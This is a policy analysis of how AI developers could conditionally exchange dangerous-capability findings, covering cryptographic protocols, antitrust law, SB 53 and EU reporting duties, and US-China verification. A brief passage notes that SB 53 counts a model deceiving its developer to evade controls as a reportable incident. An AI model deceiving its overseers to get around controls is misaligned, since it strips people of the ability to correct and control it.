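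On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by its unreleased models, on some structured-lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, assessed it the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack as quasi-polynomial, which means the number of steps it needs grows much more slowly than an exponential as the problem size *n* increases. If an attack needed 2ⁿ steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². If it needed *n* to the power log₂ *n* steps, the same change would raise the number only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

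Those figures illustrate growth rates, not the computation needed to break a real system. Against ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new attack takes vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already impractical. It would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The improvement matters less in practice partly because these standards keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by adding components. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether this will make the standards easier to break. It also mentions separate attacks for ordinary computers that exploit structured lattices and are slightly faster than exponential. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the case for them.

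Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind the two standards. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

On 2 December the NSA and two other US offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin write that it was unclear whether the announcement referred to Anthropic's research. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster, but did not change its guidance on the lattice standards. A day later the US standards agency said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster (NIST, 2026).

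The tools for A and B's exchange depend on different problems, so a future breakthrough would expose different things:

| Tool | What it relies on | What a later break could expose or allow |
|---|---|---|
| **Commitments and Merkle trees** | Hashes | Unopened parts of a report, if the hash leaks its input |
| **Many zkVM proofs** | Hashes | Forged new proofs |
| **Groth16 proofs** | Elliptic curves | Forged new proofs, but not the secrets behind old ones |
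| **CDS with a referee** | Shared random numbers | Nothing, if the random numbers and messages stay private |
| **CDS with Paillier encryption** | Factoring | B's encrypted inputs |
| **Fully homomorphic encryption** | Usually structured lattices | All the encrypted inputs |
| **Garbled circuits** | Ordinary ciphers or hashes, plus public-key encryption for oblivious transfer | B's inputs, if the oblivious transfer fails |
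| **MPC by secret sharing** | An honest majority of servers, in some versions | Nothing, unless enough servers pool their pieces |
| **Secure enclaves** | Mostly elliptic curves, for attestation and incoming data | Recorded inputs, and forged new attestations |

For data that must stay secret for a long time, *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) recommends MPC that doesn't rely on any hard mathematical problem. CDS with a referee doesn't rely on one either. A could use it to release the report itself, which would leave no encrypted file to attack. A one-megabyte report would need about 31,000 pieces of 256 bits, each with fresh random numbers. The developers and the referee would have to exchange their messages over lines that nobody could tap, or encrypt them with random keys that were as long as the messages and delivered by hand.

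For everything else, CIRG suggests combining schemes that rely on different mathematics and designing systems so that their owners can replace a broken part quickly. If A encrypted its report key with a lattice-based scheme and a second scheme that used different mathematics, a thief would have to break both. Replacing a broken scheme protects only future exchanges, because B may have kept the old messages.

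### After a lawful release

If the condition holds, B gets A's report in readable form, and the protocol can't control what happens to it next. An engineer might take the elicitation method to her next job, or a court might order B to produce the report. B could also use A's method, without A's agreement, to raise its own model's score from 64 to 80 and qualify for an exchange with a third developer that requires a score of 75.

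Adding noise to the result gives some lasting protection. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* notes that the guarantee of differential privacy holds however the recipient later uses the result. Noise works for a count of developers with dangerous models, but not for an elicitation method, which is useful only if it is accurate.

A can make a leaked report less convincing. If A signs the report, B can prove to anyone that A wrote it. Instead, A could attach a tag made with a key that both developers share. B would know that the report came from A, because only the two of them could have made the tag and B didn't. But B could have made the same tag, so it wouldn't prove to outsiders that A wrote the report. The drawback is that a regulator couldn't rely on the tag either. A could also give each recipient a slightly different version to help trace leaks, although a careful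 leaker would rewrite the text first.

Treaty organisations restrict information according to its sensitivity. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes data on nuclear reactors, while the nuclear test-ban organisation shares its seismic and radioactivity data only with member states. Some information, including the identity of certain states that have made declarations, is closely guarded. A and B could similarly let a warning that a capability exists circulate more widely than the score, and limit the elicitation method to a few named readers. If one of those readers leaked the method, A could withhold future reports but couldn't undo the leak.

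## Agreements between companies and between states

Cryptography can enforce a condition only after someone has written it, and it can't settle an argument about whether B's safeguard was running. Two companies could deal with both problems in a contract that names the test, the threshold, the safeguard and the evaluator, and sends disputes to a private arbitrator who can hear evidence in secret. Punishing a cheat is harder, because American courts usually refuse to enforce an agreed payment far above any reasonable estimate of the injured side's loss. A deposit of $2.5 billion might be large enough to deter B but much more than A would lose by not getting B's report, in which case B could sue to get the money back.

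### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could take on some of this work. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The companies modelled it on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

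The Authority could maintain the standard list of tests and thresholds, and its certified auditors could sign the scores. But nobody has set out its enforcement powers. FINRA can punish brokers because US law requires most of them to belong to such a body, so a firm that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public. An AI developer that left a purely private body could keep selling its models.

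The founders have also left open whether the Authority would run tests itself or leave them to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report. They don't expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models. Some people in the industry fear the Authority will become a barrier to new competitors. A new competitor might hesitate to let three larger rivals write the condition under which it learns of a danger.

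### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which take part in the Frontier Model Forum's information sharing, did not sign.

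Each company promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

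In December, the six companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

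An auditor with access to B's machines could confirm that B tested the model it actually uses, which no protocol can do alone. But the promised audits have a different purpose. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes controls to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor could approve those controls without measuring how well the model can attack a network on request. A and B would have to extend the auditor's job to include the score. They would also need to choose the auditor together, or at least let each veto the other's choice, because B will be paying its own auditor.

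The task force would be a poor judge of disputes with foreign companies, since the US director of national intelligence chairs it.

### American antitrust law

A deal between A and B would also have to satisfy antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on or tell each other. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

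Exchanges of information usually fall under the rule of reason. In the *Gypsum* case of 1978, the US Supreme Court said that even exchanging price data doesn't always harm competition and can sometimes help it. Courts are more suspicious when a few firms dominate the market and when the information is secret, recent and specific to one company. All of these conditions would apply to A and B. The score of an unreleased model is a clue to a future product. If A learned that B was eight points behind, it might release its own model later or charge more for it.

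Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation between developers. The safeguard in A and B's condition may be a bigger legal problem than the reports, because it is an agreement about how both will run their products. Pointing to their good intentions would be a weak defence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a case in which engineers argued that competing on price would make their work unsafe, and the Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the policy behind antitrust law. A and B would do better to argue that their exchange helps competition, for example because customers buy more from developers whose models they can trust.

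Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024. They had already withdrawn older guidance that described "safety zones", according to American Action Forum, a policy institute. On 23 February 2026 the two agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). In a statement quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics, Anthropic said that more clarity would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards".

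Legal uncertainty already affects less sensitive exchanges. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation of their models, but they were unsure how much the law let them share. If the companies hesitate to share information about attacks that affect them all, they will probably hesitate more to share their own test scores.

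A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department expects to challenge a plan. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, recommends these letters to keep a coalition of AI companies from becoming a cartel. Just Security, a law and policy journal, objects that these reviews and the FTC's advisory opinions often take months, which is too long when collaboration is urgent. The delay matters less for a permanent scheme with fixed dates and a standard condition, because A and B could submit the rules and the program for review before either had a finding.

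Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would probably cover A's report. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, OpenAI's policy chief said the companies could coordinate on safety without a waiver (Claims Journal).

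Some AI companies went further and asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for coordinated slowdowns, though many wanted guidance. One thought the engineers' case might bar agencies from weighing safety against lost competition at all. A and B's exchange is easier to defend than a slowdown, as long as it leaves each free to decide when to release its model.

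### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that have the purpose or effect of restricting competition. Under EU case law, a single exchange of sensitive information can be enough to violate Article 101. If a company receives a rival's plans and stays in the market, authorities presume that it took those plans into account. The company can rebut this presumption, for instance by publicly distancing itself from the exchange.

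An agreed safeguard could break competition law if it keeps companies from doing more. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. To reduce this risk, A and B should make their safeguard a minimum and say explicitly that either may do more.

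Article 101 allows a restrictive agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. The "no more than necessary" test gives A and B a legal reason to use a protocol. If a program can establish that both scores are at least 60 without revealing them, the companies will struggle to explain why their staff needed to see the scores.

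### Whether a protocol lowers the legal risk

The withdrawn American safety zones give some idea of what used to reassure regulators. One of them, written for health care but applied more widely, covered surveys of prices and wages. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five providers, none contributing more than 25%. It also had to be impossible to work out what a particular provider had reported.

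A protocol through which 20 developers learn how many of them scored at least 60 is much like such a survey, but A and B's exchange is not, because only two companies take part, the scores are current and each company learns something specific about the other. The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors suggest ways to limit who sees sensitive data, such as an independent trustee or a "clean team" of staff with no role in commercial decisions. A secure enclave could do the trustee's job during the exchange, but A and B would still need clean teams to read the reports afterwards.

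The protocol would also let A and B show a regulator the exact program they ran, using its hash as proof, so the regulator could confirm that it had no way to exchange prices or release dates. But regulators might distrust an encrypted channel between rivals if they couldn't check what passed through it. A and B could keep sealed copies of their inputs for a court to open, but thieves could steal those copies.

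Hiding the raw data isn't a complete defence, however. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using private lease data they supplied. The department argued that this harmed competition. A court would similarly ask what A and B did with the answer. Each learns from a "yes" that the other's model is close to its own, which could be enough to help them coordinate their prices or releases.

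Regulators have not yet said how they would treat a protocol like this. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, has asked that the US agencies' new guidance cover both safety-testing coordination and information sharing linked to privacy-enhancing technologies. For now, the protocol probably reduces A and B's legal risk when the condition fails, since almost nothing passes between them, but reduces it less when the condition holds.

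### Findings that developers must already report

A developer can't offer a rival a report in exchange for something if the law already requires the developer to publish that report. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control.

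The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show they comply with the Act.

| Stage | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | No immediate report of a high test score | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that the model will meet it |
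| **Internal use** | Regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to the state, normally every three months | Continuing risk assessment |
| **Release** | Public report that summarises the risk assessments | Detailed model report to the EU's AI Office |
| **Serious incident** | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

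SB 53's incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A high score on a cyberattack test is not an incident, so A could find that its unreleased model scores 72 and have nothing to report to California until its next summary. The summary wouldn't have to contain the elicitation method, and the state wouldn't pass it to B. A dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold could fall outside SB 53 altogether.

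A and B could still conditionally exchange pre-release scores, elicitation methods and other technical details. Their contract should state that nothing in it delays a legally required report or stops an employee from contacting the authorities, since SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks. A and B would also have to update the condition as the law changed. If California began to require public reports of every score above 60, for example, they would have only the methods left to trade.

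### Should a warning ever depend on a condition?

Many people would object that a company aware of a grave danger should warn those at risk, whatever its rivals do. If A's model can shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know even if B's model scored only 50. American law partly supports this view. Manufacturers generally have to warn customers about known dangers in the products they sell, but this duty doesn't clearly extend to unreleased models.

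Conditional exchange could also create bad incentives. If a score of 60 unlocks a rival's report, a developer whose model scores 58 has a reason to make it slightly more dangerous. A developer might also hold back findings to trade later.

Supporters can reply that without a conditional exchange, developers would usually stay silent, as in the reveal-or-withhold game. If A would never have told B about the elicitation method, a conditional exchange delays nothing. This argument is much weaker for information that A would have disclosed anyway. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about the cryptographic weaknesses they found without waiting for a rival to meet a threshold.

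A and B can avoid most of the conflict by dividing the report. The government or the affected companies would immediately receive whatever defenders need, such as a description of the attack and the repairs that would stop it. Only the exact score and the elicitation method would wait for B. Sometimes a defender may need the method to reproduce the attack. An independent evaluator could decide such cases, favoring disclosure to the defender when in doubt. To deter developers from raising their scores to qualify, the agreement could count only tests that an evaluator had scheduled in advance, though a determined developer could still train for them.

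### The United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel is useful after something has gone wrong. For example, if one country's AI agent breaks into the other's networks, its government could use the channel to explain that this was an accident, though the channel wouldn't prove that the explanation is true. The two governments could also use it to exchange commitments and agree on dates for inspections without creating a new institution.

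If A and B were states, no court would have authority over them. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a country that breaks its nuclear safeguards agreement to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China can each veto the council's resolutions. The main way either state could punish the other for cheating would be to stop exchanging reports.

The payoffs from the reveal-or-withhold table show when this would be enough. Each side gets 3 per round if both reveal. A side that cheats gets 4 once and nothing afterwards, because the other never reveals again. If *δ* is the chance that there will be another round each time, honest exchange is worth 3 / (1 − *δ*) on average, so it pays to stay honest if

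3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 4,

which means that *δ* must be at least 25%. But if exclusive knowledge of one finding were worth 30 instead of 4, *δ* would have to be at least 90%. States may be that confident about routine exchanges, but probably not about a capability that could decide a war. The calculation also assumes that each side would notice the cheating.

### Nuclear locks and Pakistan

Even an honest exchange could make a rival more dangerous. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) compares sharing AI safety knowledge with sharing permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States shared these locks with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. It did not share them with Pakistan because American officials feared that, with better control over its weapons,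 Pakistan would keep them closer to readiness, which could increase the overall risk.

For example, suppose a lock halves the chance of an unauthorised launch on each day that a weapon is ready for use. If the country responds by keeping the weapon ready on three times as many days, the total risk rises by 50%. A and B's safeguard could also raise the total risk. If A taught B how to build a monitor that blocks most requests for help with attacks, B might release a model that it would otherwise have kept private.

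Safety knowledge can also improve an AI model directly. RAND notes that a developer could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, and that research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. RAND sees some truth in the counterargument that Chinese researchers will discover most of the same things anyway, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

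RAND therefore considers it safer to discuss topics such as risk management, incident reporting and "red lines", the thresholds at which a capability becomes a serious concern. A red line closely resembles the condition in A and B's agreement. The two governments could agree on what counts as a dangerous score without exchanging a method for reaching it. RAND also found that earlier contact between experts helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear locks, while a lack of contact hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan. This is a reason to start such talks before either side has an urgent finding.

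A 2025 study led by Oxford researchers, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared research areas by whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. It concluded that verification and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation. Conditional disclosure belongs to both. American and Chinese cryptographers could design a protocol together and try to break it using made-up scores, without either side learning anything about the other country's models.

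### Are the tools for verifying a treaty ready?

An agreement between states would probably need to cover more than one exchange, since each state would want to know that the other wasn't hiding a stronger model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules on AI development and deployment involving thousands of advanced chips, without exposing secrets. It finds six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into AI chips, including confidential computing, which uses secure enclaves to protect data while a chip works on it. Two use separate devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

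Using several approaches together helps because a state that broke into an enclave would still have to deceive the monitoring devices and keep its own engineers quiet. If three independent checks each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a violator would escape all three only one time in eight. According to the study, though, many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested against serious attacks. Enclaves are already on sale, but they are not ready for use between two hostile states that distrust each other's chips.

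*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also finds that many of the best technical solutions are not yet feasible. Its outlook for reaching an agreement soon is more optimistic, because countries could often make up for missing technology by granting more access, such as letting inspectors into data centres. But inspectors might see how many chips the host has and how it connects them, which the host may want to hide as much as the score.
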